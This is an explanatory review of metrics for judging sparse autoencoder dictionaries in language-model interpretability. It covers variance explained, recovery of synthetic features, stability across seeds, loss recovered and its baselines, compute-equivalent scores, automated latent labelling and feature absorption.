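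Variance explained was a poor guide to which designs had the best MCC and F1. Matryoshka dictionaries scored highest on both despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit dictionaries, which choose latents one at a time to fit what the previous ones left unexplained, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit explained even more variance while its MCC and F1 got worse. It was apparently using the accidental overlaps between features to improve its reconstruction.

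Stronger correlations between features also raised variance explained and slightly lowered F1. The two-feature example predicts this, because a merged latent reconstructs the input more accurately when its features occur together more often.

The best dictionaries reached an F1 of about 0.88. Probes trained with the true labels for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974, so the activations contained enough information to detect those features more accurately than the dictionaries did.

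Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking, with TopK recovering the features best and Matryoshka worst. They used different training settings, and their recovery score lets several features share one latent, so the results are not directly comparable. We should be wary of choosing a design from either ranking. But both groups found that good reconstruction did not guarantee good recovery. In Korznikov and colleagues' runs, a TopK dictionary with 20 active latents and a BatchTopK dictionary with 100 both explained about 89% to 90% of the variance, yet the average best cosine with the true features was 0.64 for the TopK dictionary and 0.49 for the BatchTopK one.

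### Is artificial data harder than a real model?

Korznikov and colleagues argue that their first test was easier than reality because its features fire independently and real ones do not. They think a more realistic setting would only make recovery harder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly call *SynthSAEBench* a lower-bound test. Every feature in it is a single direction, as the theory behind dictionaries assumes, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model. Real activations may also contain noise, or features that no single direction can represent. The Conjecture researchers suggested both as possible reasons why their results on a small language model differed so much from their toy results.

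In one respect, though, the 3,200-feature test is probably harder than recovering features from a real model. It packs so many random directions into 100 dimensions that a typical feature has a cosine of about 0.35 with its nearest neighbour. The figure is about 0.15 in *SynthSAEBench*, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would produce the same value in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Features in a larger space overlap less by chance, so they should be easier to separate. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so nobody can say whether these differences cancel out.

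Success on artificial data may not carry over to real activations, where TopK had no clear advantage over versions of itself with parts frozen at random values. Korznikov and colleagues now regard its near-perfect recovery on artificial data as an artefact of the simple setup.

Because of this uncertainty, we can't infer that a dictionary for a real model finds only 7% to 9% of its features. The uncertainty matters less for the threshold, because one clear counterexample is enough to refute the rule that high variance explained means the right features, and these experiments provide several. Anyone who wants to keep the rule for language models needs to explain what makes them different.

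### How close counts as a match

Recovery rates also depend on how similar a latent and a feature must be to count as a match. The 2022 Conjecture report found each true feature's highest cosine similarity with any latent and averaged these values, without using a cut-off. The language model's true features were unknown, so the report compared dictionaries with one another, on the grounds that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but there is "only one way to be right".

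Plotting the individual values made a cut-off look reasonable. *Research update: Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* (2023) compared dictionaries of different sizes for a tiny language model. The latents' highest cosines formed two groups, near 0.3 and near 1. Values below 0.5 looked almost the same as those between random vectors, which suggested that these latents had no real counterpart. A post from the following month, *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, used high agreement between two dictionaries as a sign that a latent was real, though its author later found more low-agreement latents that also seemed meaningful.

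Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, also found two groups and set the threshold between them at 0.7. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, took the same number from an earlier paper by Leask and colleagues. Korznikov and colleagues used 0.8 without deriving it. Some work on toy models uses a stricter 0.9, apparently by habit.

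The table shows what each cut-off allows. The third column is the squared cosine, and the last column is the cosine that a latent just meeting the cut-off could still have with a second, unrelated feature at right angles to the first.

| Cut-off | Angle between latent and feature | Share of the feature's squared length captured | Possible cosine with a second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 46° | 49% | 0.71 |
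| 0.8 | 37° | 64% | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 81% | 0.44 |

All three cut-offs are far above the cosine expected by chance in a large activation space, so they rule out accidental matches. They are much less effective at ruling out mixtures. The halfway latent in the two-feature example has a cosine of 0.71 with each feature, so it would count as recovering both at a cut-off of 0.7 and neither at 0.8.

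Researchers who report a share of recovered latents can show how it changes with the cut-off instead of relying on one number. Gerasimov and colleagues did this and found that stricter cut-offs lowered the share of latents that recurred between dictionaries but didn't change the ranking of the designs.

### Training the same dictionary twice

Researchers can test one implication of the "right features" claim without knowing the right features in advance. If training finds a unique set of features, it should find the same set again from a different random starting point, or seed.

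Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the latents one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same match both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. On Pythia 160M, a small model, 42% of the roughly 32,000 latents in a dictionary were shared, and on Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 were. Even with nine dictionaries trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the others.

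Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, such as one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that we should treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

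Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 and called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. When they raised the number of active latents from 32 to 80, variance explained rose from 86% to 90%, but the share of stable latents fell from 62% to 50% and the share of unstable latents rose from 5% to 12%. A researcher who chose among these settings by variance explained would pick the dictionary with the least reproducible latents.

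A dictionary can both reconstruct well and have mostly stable latents. One JumpReLU dictionary explained 90% of the variance with only 4% of its latents unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries from latents that recurred across many runs, and after brief further training these reconstructed nearly as well as ordinary ones.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic about reproducibility. Paired latents in their TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M had an average cosine similarity of 0.80. This is compatible with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, because an average similarity and a share above a cut-off are different quantities. Song and colleagues also used smaller dictionaries, trained them on a different part of the model, and chose the settings that gave the highest agreement. The groups do disagree about which design is most stable. Song and colleagues got the best agreement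 from TopK and BatchTopK, while Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained with a penalty on firing strengths were more stable than TopK.

Agreement was again worst for rare latents. In Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries, the average cosine was 0.51 for latents that fired on fewer than about 2.4 tokens in a million and 0.96 for the most frequent group. This fits the results on artificial data, where dictionaries missed the rare features.

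### What disagreement between seeds means

A latent can fail to recur across seeds for reasons other than noise. Song and colleagues tested dictionaries with twice as many latents as there were true features. The latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 with latents from another seed, because several latents could represent the same feature acceptably and each run learned different ones. Low agreement between seeds can therefore make a dictionary look worse than it is.

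Gerasimov and colleagues found a different, geometric explanation. Individual unstable latents rarely recurred across runs, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space each time. To see how this could happen, they planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. Dictionaries found the other 80 almost every time. Latents in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. In part of a real dictionary, too, the region covered may be reliable while the directions inside it are arbitrary. They don't claim that this accounts for every unstable latent.

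Removing the unstable latents also reduced variance explained much less than removing stable ones did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for how rarely they fired. Variance explained is therefore a poor way to detect unstable latents. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds along with reconstruction error, and describing a dictionary as one valid approximation among several. Measuring stability requires training at least one more dictionary, which is expensive for a large model.

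High agreement between seeds doesn't prove that the latents are right, because training can produce the same wrong latents every time. If merging two features lowers the loss, as it can in the two-feature example, dictionaries trained with different seeds may all contain the same latent halfway between them. An L0 that is too low could cause such merging throughout a dictionary, and comparing seeds would not reveal it.

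## Putting the reconstruction back into the model

Variance explained weights each part of an activation by its size, which can be a poor guide to importance because a small part can affect later layers more than a large one. Researchers therefore also replace the real activation with the reconstruction and measure how well the model still predicts text.

### How the test works

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, and researchers average this loss over a sample of text. An average loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%, and an average loss of 3 means about 5%.

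To test a dictionary, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the sample as usual and record its average loss, $L_{\text{orig}}$.
2. Run it on the same text again, but replace every activation at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, so that the later layers work from the copy. Record the loss, $L_{\text{spliced}}$.
3. Run it a third time with that layer's activations set to zero, and record $L_{\text{zero}}$.
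4. Compute the share of the damage from zeroing that the reconstruction avoids:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

A dictionary that leaves the loss unchanged scores 100%, and one that raises the loss as much as zeroing the activations scores 0%. Scores can also fall outside this range. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) got more than 100% at one site in Gemma-7B. They found that the text they used differed from the model's training data, and that they could lower the loss at this site just by substituting the average activation. The score above 100% came from this mismatch, so it doesn't show that the dictionary was unusually good.

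The test captures differences that reconstruction error misses. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that in GPT-2 small, TopK dictionaries raised the loss less than other designs with the same reconstruction error. Among TopK dictionaries with the same L0, the loss increase closely followed reconstruction error. Reconstruction error is therefore a reasonable guide within one design but can mislead in comparisons between designs. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, reports a sharper conflict between the two measures. At a fixed L0 in the middle layers, variance explained improved as models grew, but the spliced models' behaviour moved further from the original.

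### Where the score came from

Researchers reported a percentage of loss recovered before they used the measure for dictionaries. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed a way to test a hypothesis about how a model produces a behaviour. A researcher replaces the activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs, then checks whether the model still performs well. They set the 0% point at the loss after shuffling the correct labels, so that the labels no longer matched the model's outputs.

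The method's appendix, *Causal scrubbing*, says that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and serves mainly to compare losses. For example, one early application tested an explanation of a small model that judged whether sequences of brackets were balanced. The explanation recovered 72% of the loss but left the model with a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, so always answering "26% likely" would have given a loss of only 0.57.

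Bricken and colleagues used the same arithmetic for dictionaries in 2023, with a zeroed layer as the baseline. Later papers on dictionaries take the definition from them. Causal scrubbing is clearly a forerunner, but it is uncertain whether Bricken and colleagues borrowed the metric from it.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken et al. studied the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token position separately, in a one-layer model. Their main dictionary of 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss, and one of 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. They did not propose either figure as a standard, and said readers should take both with "a significant grain of salt". They expected a long tail of features, so each further percentage point would require more latents than the last. They also doubted that every latent counted in the 79% was cleanly interpretable.

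Bricken and colleagues raised two more serious reservations in an appendix. They regarded the percentage as an overestimate because a zeroed MLP "may be an especially bad baseline". They also reported, without showing the data, that they could reach similarly high percentages by training a new model from scratch with a small MLP. Much of the original MLP's benefit is apparently easy to obtain, and a dictionary can score highly by preserving only that part. They still thought the 79% measured something real, because switching off individual latents changed the model's predictions in the expected way.

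### One dictionary, three scores

Suppose a model's loss rises from 2 to 3 when a researcher splices in a dictionary. The table shows how this dictionary scores against three baselines. The losses are illustrative.

| Baseline | Baseline loss | Loss recovered | Highest spliced loss that passes a 95% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations set to zero | 13 | 91% | 2.55 |
| Activations set to their average | 8 | 83% | 2.30 |
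| A weak language model | 5 | 67% | 2.15 |

The dictionary passes a 90% cut-off with the zero baseline but fails it with the other two, so readers can't properly judge a score without knowing which baseline was used.

The main argument for zeroing is that new results remain comparable with older ones. It also avoids having to choose which text to average over. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used zeroing for comparability but argue that the average activation is a better-justified baseline. A dictionary with no active latents still outputs its bias, a fixed vector that carries no information about the text, yet it gets a positive score with a zero baseline. With the average activation as the baseline, the score approaches zero as L0 does. *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* also divides the loss increase from the reconstruction by the loss increase from substituting the average.

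*Causal scrubbing* objects to both baselines. A vector of zeros or an average may not resemble any activation the model produces on real text, so the model can perform better or worse with it than it should. The alternative is to substitute the activation from another, randomly chosen input, which is at least realistic. The weak language model in the last row is a more demanding comparison than any of these because it has already learned common words and basic grammar.

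The choice of baseline does not affect how dictionaries rank at a single site. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that changing the baseline stretches or shifts the scale without changing the order, so their comparison of two designs would have come out the same. The choice becomes a problem when someone uses a percentage from such a comparison as a cut-off.

### The same damage at different sites

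The score also depends on where in the model the researcher splices in the reconstruction. Each layer's MLP and attention heads add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Zeroing the residual stream therefore removes everything the model has computed so far, whereas zeroing one MLP removes only that MLP's contribution.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues published losses that show how large the difference is. Gemma-7B had a loss of 2.54 on their text. At layer 13, the loss rose to 2.56 when they zeroed the attention output, 2.59 when they zeroed the MLP output and 30.36 when they zeroed the residual stream. Suppose a dictionary at each site raises the loss by 0.01. From their figures, we calculate that the dictionaries would recover 29% of the loss at the attention output, 78% at the MLP output and 99.96% at the residual stream, although all three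 harm the model equally.

A model that ignored the text and gave each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 12.5, far below 30. A dictionary at layer 13 of Gemma-7B's residual stream that raised the model's loss to this level would still recover 64% of the loss.

Sites can even change rank when researchers stop normalising the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that residual-stream dictionaries tended to recover much more of the loss than MLP or attention dictionaries. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) reported the raw increase in loss for a newer family of models. Residual-stream dictionaries consistently raised the loss most, although they left roughly the same share of variance unexplained as dictionaries at the other sites.

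The raw increase in loss avoids the baseline problem and can be used to compare sites within one model. It is less useful for comparing models, because a language model gets harder to improve as its loss falls. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 therefore undoes far more training than an increase from 4.5 to 5.0.

### Measuring the loss in training compute

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* proposes a scale based on training computation. A language model's loss falls fairly predictably as developers use more computation to train it. A researcher can therefore splice a dictionary's reconstruction into the model, record the loss, and work out how much computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. Dividing that amount by the computation used to train the original model gives a compute-equivalent score.

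The paper applies this to a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. Against a zero baseline, the dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss. But with the dictionary's reconstruction spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

A simple calculation shows how both figures can be true. Suppose, again for illustration, that loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is training compute, the original loss is 2, and the zeroed loss is 13.

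| Compute-equivalent score | Spliced loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.07 | 99.4% |
| 10% | 2.24 | 97.8% |
| 1% | 2.52 | 95.3% |
| 0.1% | 2.83 | 92.5% |

Loss recovered drops by only 2.5 percentage points from the second row to the third, while the equivalent compute falls tenfold. A 90% cut-off would accept a dictionary that raises the model's loss to that of a model trained with less than 0.1% of the compute.

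Researchers disagree about how far to adopt this measure. Some object that the score takes a lot of work to compute, because it requires losses for smaller models trained in a similar way, and the curve between compute and loss is difficult to fit precisely enough. Supporters reply that small models take little compute to train compared with the large one, and that many model families already include them. Some critics of dictionaries suspect that most would score between 1% and 10%, or lower, but this is a guess from extrapolated curves, since few papers report enough data to make the conversion.

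A dictionary with a low compute-equivalent score can still be useful, because it could represent a concept well enough to detect it while losing a great deal of other information. The score matters more when the goal is a complete account of the model's computation. It matters especially for tracing a circuit through several layers, which requires splicing in a dictionary at each layer, and the errors may accumulate.

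Compute equivalence also shares a weakness of the loss it is based on. A large model could lose many specialised abilities and still predict common words correctly, so the loss may rise only modestly even when the model's internal structure is extensively damaged.

### Errors that do more harm than random ones

A dictionary's errors could be harmless noise spread over many directions, or they could be concentrated where the model is sensitive. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) discusses a finding by Wes Gurnee, who compared the two possibilities.

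Gurnee tested dictionaries for the residual stream of GPT-2 small on about 2 million tokens of text. For each activation, he measured the distance between the original and the reconstruction, then chose a random point at the same distance from the original. He substituted each of the two for the original activation and compared the effects on the model's predictions.

He measured the effect mainly with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P(t)$ is the probability the original model gives to token $t$ and $Q(t)$ the probability after splicing, it is

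$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Loss is less strict because it uses only the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose that token is "Paris", and the original model gives it 40% and "Lyon" 30%. A spliced model that gives "Paris" 40% and "banana" 30% has the same loss on this token, even though "banana" is clearly a worse guess than "Lyon".

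For the residual stream, reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of the same size, depending on the layer. The gap persisted when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, so errors accumulating across the text could not fully explain it. The gap was also not caused by reconstructions tending to be too short, a known side effect of penalising firing strengths. For dictionaries trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

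The results vary widely around the average. For individual tokens, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random errors. Many reconstructions were about as harmful as a typical random error, but many others were far worse. He found no link between the harm and how common the token was, and did not identify the cause.

Part of the explanation may be that random errors are an easy comparison. A random error in a space of 768 dimensions is spread thinly, and much of it probably falls in directions that later layers barely use. If a dictionary leaves out a feature, the whole error lies along a direction that later layers may depend on.

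*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* confirms that errors are systematic. A linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. Larger dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same passages as smaller ones.

Adding latents should steadily remove errors that come from features a dictionary has not yet learned. The part of the error that the linear formula could not predict appears to be different, because it contained fewer of these features and dictionaries trained on it did worse. The published version, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, suggests that some of the error is "introduced", meaning that the dictionary itself adds it. This explanation was proposed to fit the observations. It gives a reason to doubt that larger dictionaries will remove all the error, but it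 does not establish why reconstructions do more damage than random points.

Two dictionaries with equal reconstruction error can therefore meet the same threshold but harm the model by very different amounts. A researcher can check for this by repeating Gurnee's comparison, which needs no new training.

### Training a dictionary on the model's output

If the aim is to preserve the model's predictions, training could target them directly. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They spliced the dictionary into the model during training, kept the model's own weights fixed, and minimised the KL divergence between the predictions of the original and spliced models, along with a sparsity penalty. They call dictionaries trained this way end-to-end.

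They saw a risk that a dictionary trained this way could produce the right output by an unusual route, for instance by exploiting a transformation in a later layer that the model normally uses for something else. They therefore trained a second version with an extra term that penalised differences between the original and spliced activations in every later layer.

The table compares three dictionaries for layer 6 of GPT-2 small, which they chose because they raised the loss by similar amounts.

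| What training aims to match | L0 | Live latents | Increase in loss | Activations in later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activation at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | Fairly close to the original |
| The model's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | Much further away |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | Almost as close as in the first row |

For about the same loss increase, the ordinary dictionary needed more than twice as many active latents as the purely end-to-end one. Braun and colleagues conclude that ordinary training uses latents to represent patterns in the data that matter little to the model's predictions. The third dictionary's latents scored at least as well as ordinary ones in an automated test of interpretability. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training, but giving the ordinary method more data or more latents did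 not noticeably narrow the gap in performance.

The second row matters most for judging loss recovered. That dictionary preserved the model's predictions as well as the ordinary one did, yet it produced quite different activations in the later layers. When Braun and colleagues retrained it from another random seed, it also learned quite different latents. Evidently, many sets of latents can produce nearly the same output, so a good score on the output does not identify the right set.

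The other two kinds of dictionary were more consistent across seeds in this comparison, but only in relative terms. Paulo and Belrose later found that pairs of ordinary dictionaries shared fewer than half of their latents.

Braun and colleagues considered whether Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it, applied to their method. They answered that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for this directly. That is a fair defence of the training method, but training on the output weakens loss recovered as an acceptance test, because a good match on the output is then expected. A researcher needs some other evidence. The closeness of later activations can provide it for the purely end-to-end version, but not for the version that was also trained to match those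 activations.

A compromise is to train on reconstruction first and on the output briefly at the end. McDougall and colleagues did this for a few selected dictionaries. Their method continually rescales the output term to match the size of the reconstruction term, so one setting controls the balance between them.

### Scores for recent dictionaries

Google DeepMind (2025) released *Gemma Scope 2* in December 2025. It is a large public collection of dictionaries and related tools for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues measured the raw increase in loss on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and plotted it against L0, rather than reporting the percentage of loss recovered. They set no pass mark and noted that there is "no consensus" on a reliable metric for dictionary quality.

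Other recent work still uses the older percentage. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared dictionaries trained for a specific domain with those of the first *Gemma Scope* on Gemma 2 models. The specialised dictionaries explained roughly 15% to 20% more of the variance at every L0 tested and consistently recovered more of the loss. The two metrics agreed here, but the result does not carry over to text outside the domain, where a specialised dictionary could easily do worse.

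In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), almost every dictionary would pass any of the usual cut-offs. In one set, a dictionary trained on 5 million randomly selected tokens recovered 99.5% of the loss, and one trained on 500 million recovered 99.7%. The paper concludes that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features, which matches what Braun and colleagues saw when they changed the seed.

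Scores this close to 100% are hard to compare by eye. The lowest score in the set, 98.8%, represents four times as much damage as a score of 99.7% (1.2% of the damage from zeroing, against 0.3%). Reporting the share of the loss that a dictionary fails to recover would make such differences easier to see.

These dictionaries also had about 1,400 to 2,000 latents active per token, far above the L0 of around 200 at which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's dictionaries did best on probing tasks. Accurate reconstruction is much easier with so many active latents, so loss recovered means little without the dictionary's L0.

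### What a high score leaves open

If a dictionary raises the loss very little, its reconstructions contain most of the information that later layers use to predict ordinary text. The test cannot show that the dictionary's latents are the right units, because later layers receive only the sum $\hat{x}$, not the separate parts that were added to make it. Two dictionaries that produce the same sums get the same score, even if they have no latent in common.

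A dictionary built from the model's own neurons is an extreme example. If each neuron has two latents, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, the dictionary reproduces every activation perfectly and so recovers 100% of the loss, but it explains no more than the neurons do. Rotating all the axes together gives infinitely many other dictionaries with the same perfect score.

A limit on L0 excludes these cases, because they need about as many active latents as there are neurons. It still allows a sparse dictionary with merged latents like the one in the two-feature example, because later layers receive almost the right sum whenever both features are present.

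Averaging the loss hides other failures. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes incorrect hypotheses that recovered the full loss because the altered model did better on some inputs and worse on others. The same cancellation can happen with a dictionary. KL divergence is useful alongside loss because it is never negative, so changes on different tokens cannot offset one another.

Average scores can miss damage to rare behaviour. Suppose a model needs an ability on one token in 10,000, and a dictionary destroys it, adding 5 to the loss on each of those tokens. The average loss rises by only 0.0005. With an original loss of 2 and a zeroed loss of 13, the score falls by less than 0.005 percentage points, and average KL divergence would probably barely change either. A researcher interested in that ability has to run the splice on texts that require it and report the result separately.

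## Do the latents mean what their labels say?

Variance explained and loss recovered measure a dictionary as a whole, and neither depends on what any single latent stands for. But users usually want particular latents, such as one for deception or one for US cities, and find them by their labels. A dictionary can have millions of latents, so language models write most of the labels and also score them.

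### How a latent gets a label and a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure for neurons, and other researchers later applied it to latents. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on a large sample of text and collect passages on which the latent fires.
2. Show some of these passages to a language model, with the firing strengths, and ask it for a short description of what they have in common.
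3. Give a language model only the description and some further passages, and ask it to predict how strongly the latent fires on each token.

The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted strengths $\hat{a}$ and the real ones $a$:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\hat{a}, a)}{\sigma_{\hat{a}}\,\sigma_a}$$

In simulation scoring, a score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the latent's real activations, and 0 means the label doesn't help predict them.

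OpenAI's post of the same name reports that over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had labels scoring at least 0.8. It says such a label accounts for "most of the neuron's top-activating behavior". A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variance in firing strength on the tokens tested, so "most" is fair, but only for those tokens. The post uses 0.8 to count well-explained neurons and does not derive the threshold from any use of the labels. It also warns that a high-scoring label could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because the label describes a correlation.

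*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested these labels more strictly. It checked whether each neuron fires on all texts about its labelled concept and no others, and separately whether the neuron carries that concept's effect on the model. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and their neurons carried little to none of the concept's effect.

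Simulation is also expensive, because the scoring model has to predict a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed cheaper tests of whether a label separates passages where the latent fires from passages where it doesn't. In detection, the scoring model reads a whole passage and judges whether the latent fires in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether they are the right ones. Each test costs less than a fifth as much as the cheapest form of simulation.

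The 0.8 threshold can't be applied unchanged to these tests, because a useless label has a correlation of about 0 but an accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing, when the latent fires on half the passages. A detection accuracy of 0.8 means that one answer in five is wrong.

People can grade latents too. Bricken and colleagues used a 14-point rubric that covered the grader's confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the latent's firing and the latent's effect on the model's output. They judged latents scoring above 8 "quite interpretable", a line they drew "very subjectively". The score measures how convincing graders found the interpretations, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

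Automated scores agree moderately well with human ones. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate on a four-point scale how well 81 labels fit passages of text. The rank correlation between these ratings and the automated scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

### How the test examples move the score

EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. The table shows how these two labels, and a worthless one that predicts the latent never fires, would do on four sets of test passages. For these illustrative numbers, we assume that the strongest firings all follow "don't", and that among firings of all strengths, 60% follow "don't" and 40% follow "won't".

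| Label | 100 strongest firings | 100 firings from the whole range, 100 random silent passages | The same 100 firings, 100 silent passages containing "stop" | 10,000 random passages, with one firing and ten other uses of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" (too broad) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 99.9% |
| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 100% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| never fires | 0% | 50% | 50% | 99.99% |

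Testing a label only on the passages where its latent fires most strongly cannot show that the label is too narrow or too broad. Adding passages where the latent fires more weakly reveals a label that is too narrow. A label that is too broad still gets a perfect score until the test includes similar passages where the latent doesn't fire. Random text alone is almost useless because the latent is silent on nearly every passage.

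Simulation scoring typically mixes the strongest firings with random text, which EleutherAI argues favours broad labels. Paulo and colleagues scored each label on 100 firing passages, ten from each tenth of the range of firing strengths, and 100 silent ones. Labels that a language model had written from only the strongest firings were concise and good at rejecting silent passages, but they became much less accurate as the latent fired more weakly. Labels written from the whole range stayed more accurate on weak firings, though some were too vague to be informative. A test on only the strongest firings would have missed this difference. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of silent passages still needs work, and this weakness is why the broad label in the table passes.

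Even a good balanced score can mislead someone who plans to use the label on ordinary text. Suppose a label is right for 90% of the passages where the latent fires and 90% of those where it doesn't, and the latent fires on one passage in 10,000. Only about one in 1,100 of the passages that fit the label would then activate the latent.

A low score can also be misleading. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent with a detection score of only 0.6 that made the model produce words associated with reputation. It had no simple description in terms of the text before it, but its effect was easy to describe. They therefore also scored labels by intervening on the latents and measuring how much the resulting text helped a language model predict the label. Latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test on average, so a cut-off on fuzzing alone would discard some latents that are useful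 for steering the model.

### How much one score can be trusted

The score also depends on which test passages are randomly sampled, though it shouldn't. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. A value near 1 means latents keep their scores when the test changes, and values below 0.5 count as poor. When only the random sample changed, the value for detection was 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on the larger Apertus-8B. For simulation, it was about zero on both models. The ten best-scoring latents in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as they would by chance.

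This instability doesn't show up in averages. On Pythia, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. Averages are also a weak basis for comparing dictionary designs, because scoring choices accounted for more of the variation than the design did. For simulation on Pythia, the random sample accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%.

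Rewording a label hardly changed how latents ranked on simulation or detection, so these scores depend on the label's meaning. Fuzzing scores changed considerably, even though fuzzing agreed best with people in the earlier study. The two groups used different models and settings, and nobody has reconciled their results. Van der Ben and colleagues also used only 10,000 short passages for each collection, so larger samples would probably give steadier scores. Until someone shows that they do, a researcher who keeps every latent above a cut-off is keeping some that scored well by chance, and should score them again on fresh passages.

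### A label that is right except where the latent is silent

A steady, high score does not rule out a more systematic error. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents for the first letter of a word. They asked the model to complete lines such as "dog has the first letter:", a task they chose because the right answer is known for every token.

One latent in a public dictionary for Gemma-2-2B appeared to mean "starts with S". It fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", although the model could spell that word. A different latent, which fired on variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly on this token, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Deleting the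 "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Deleting it had little effect once Chanin and colleagues had removed the probe's direction from it.

They call this feature absorption, and the sparsity penalty favors it. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two features at right angles, each with strength 1. On the word "short", a dictionary without absorption fires one latent for each feature, with a total strength of 2. An absorbing dictionary points the "short" latent halfway between the two features and fires it with a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while the main "starts with S" latent doesn't fire. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the absorbing one uses one latent instead of two and incurs a smaller penalty. Including "starts with S" in the "short" latent never causes an error, because "short" always starts with S.

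In a toy experiment with four features, the dictionary recovered all of them when they fired independently. When one feature could fire only alongside another, the dictionary absorbed the more general feature into the latent for the more specific one. It still learned the two independent features correctly. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

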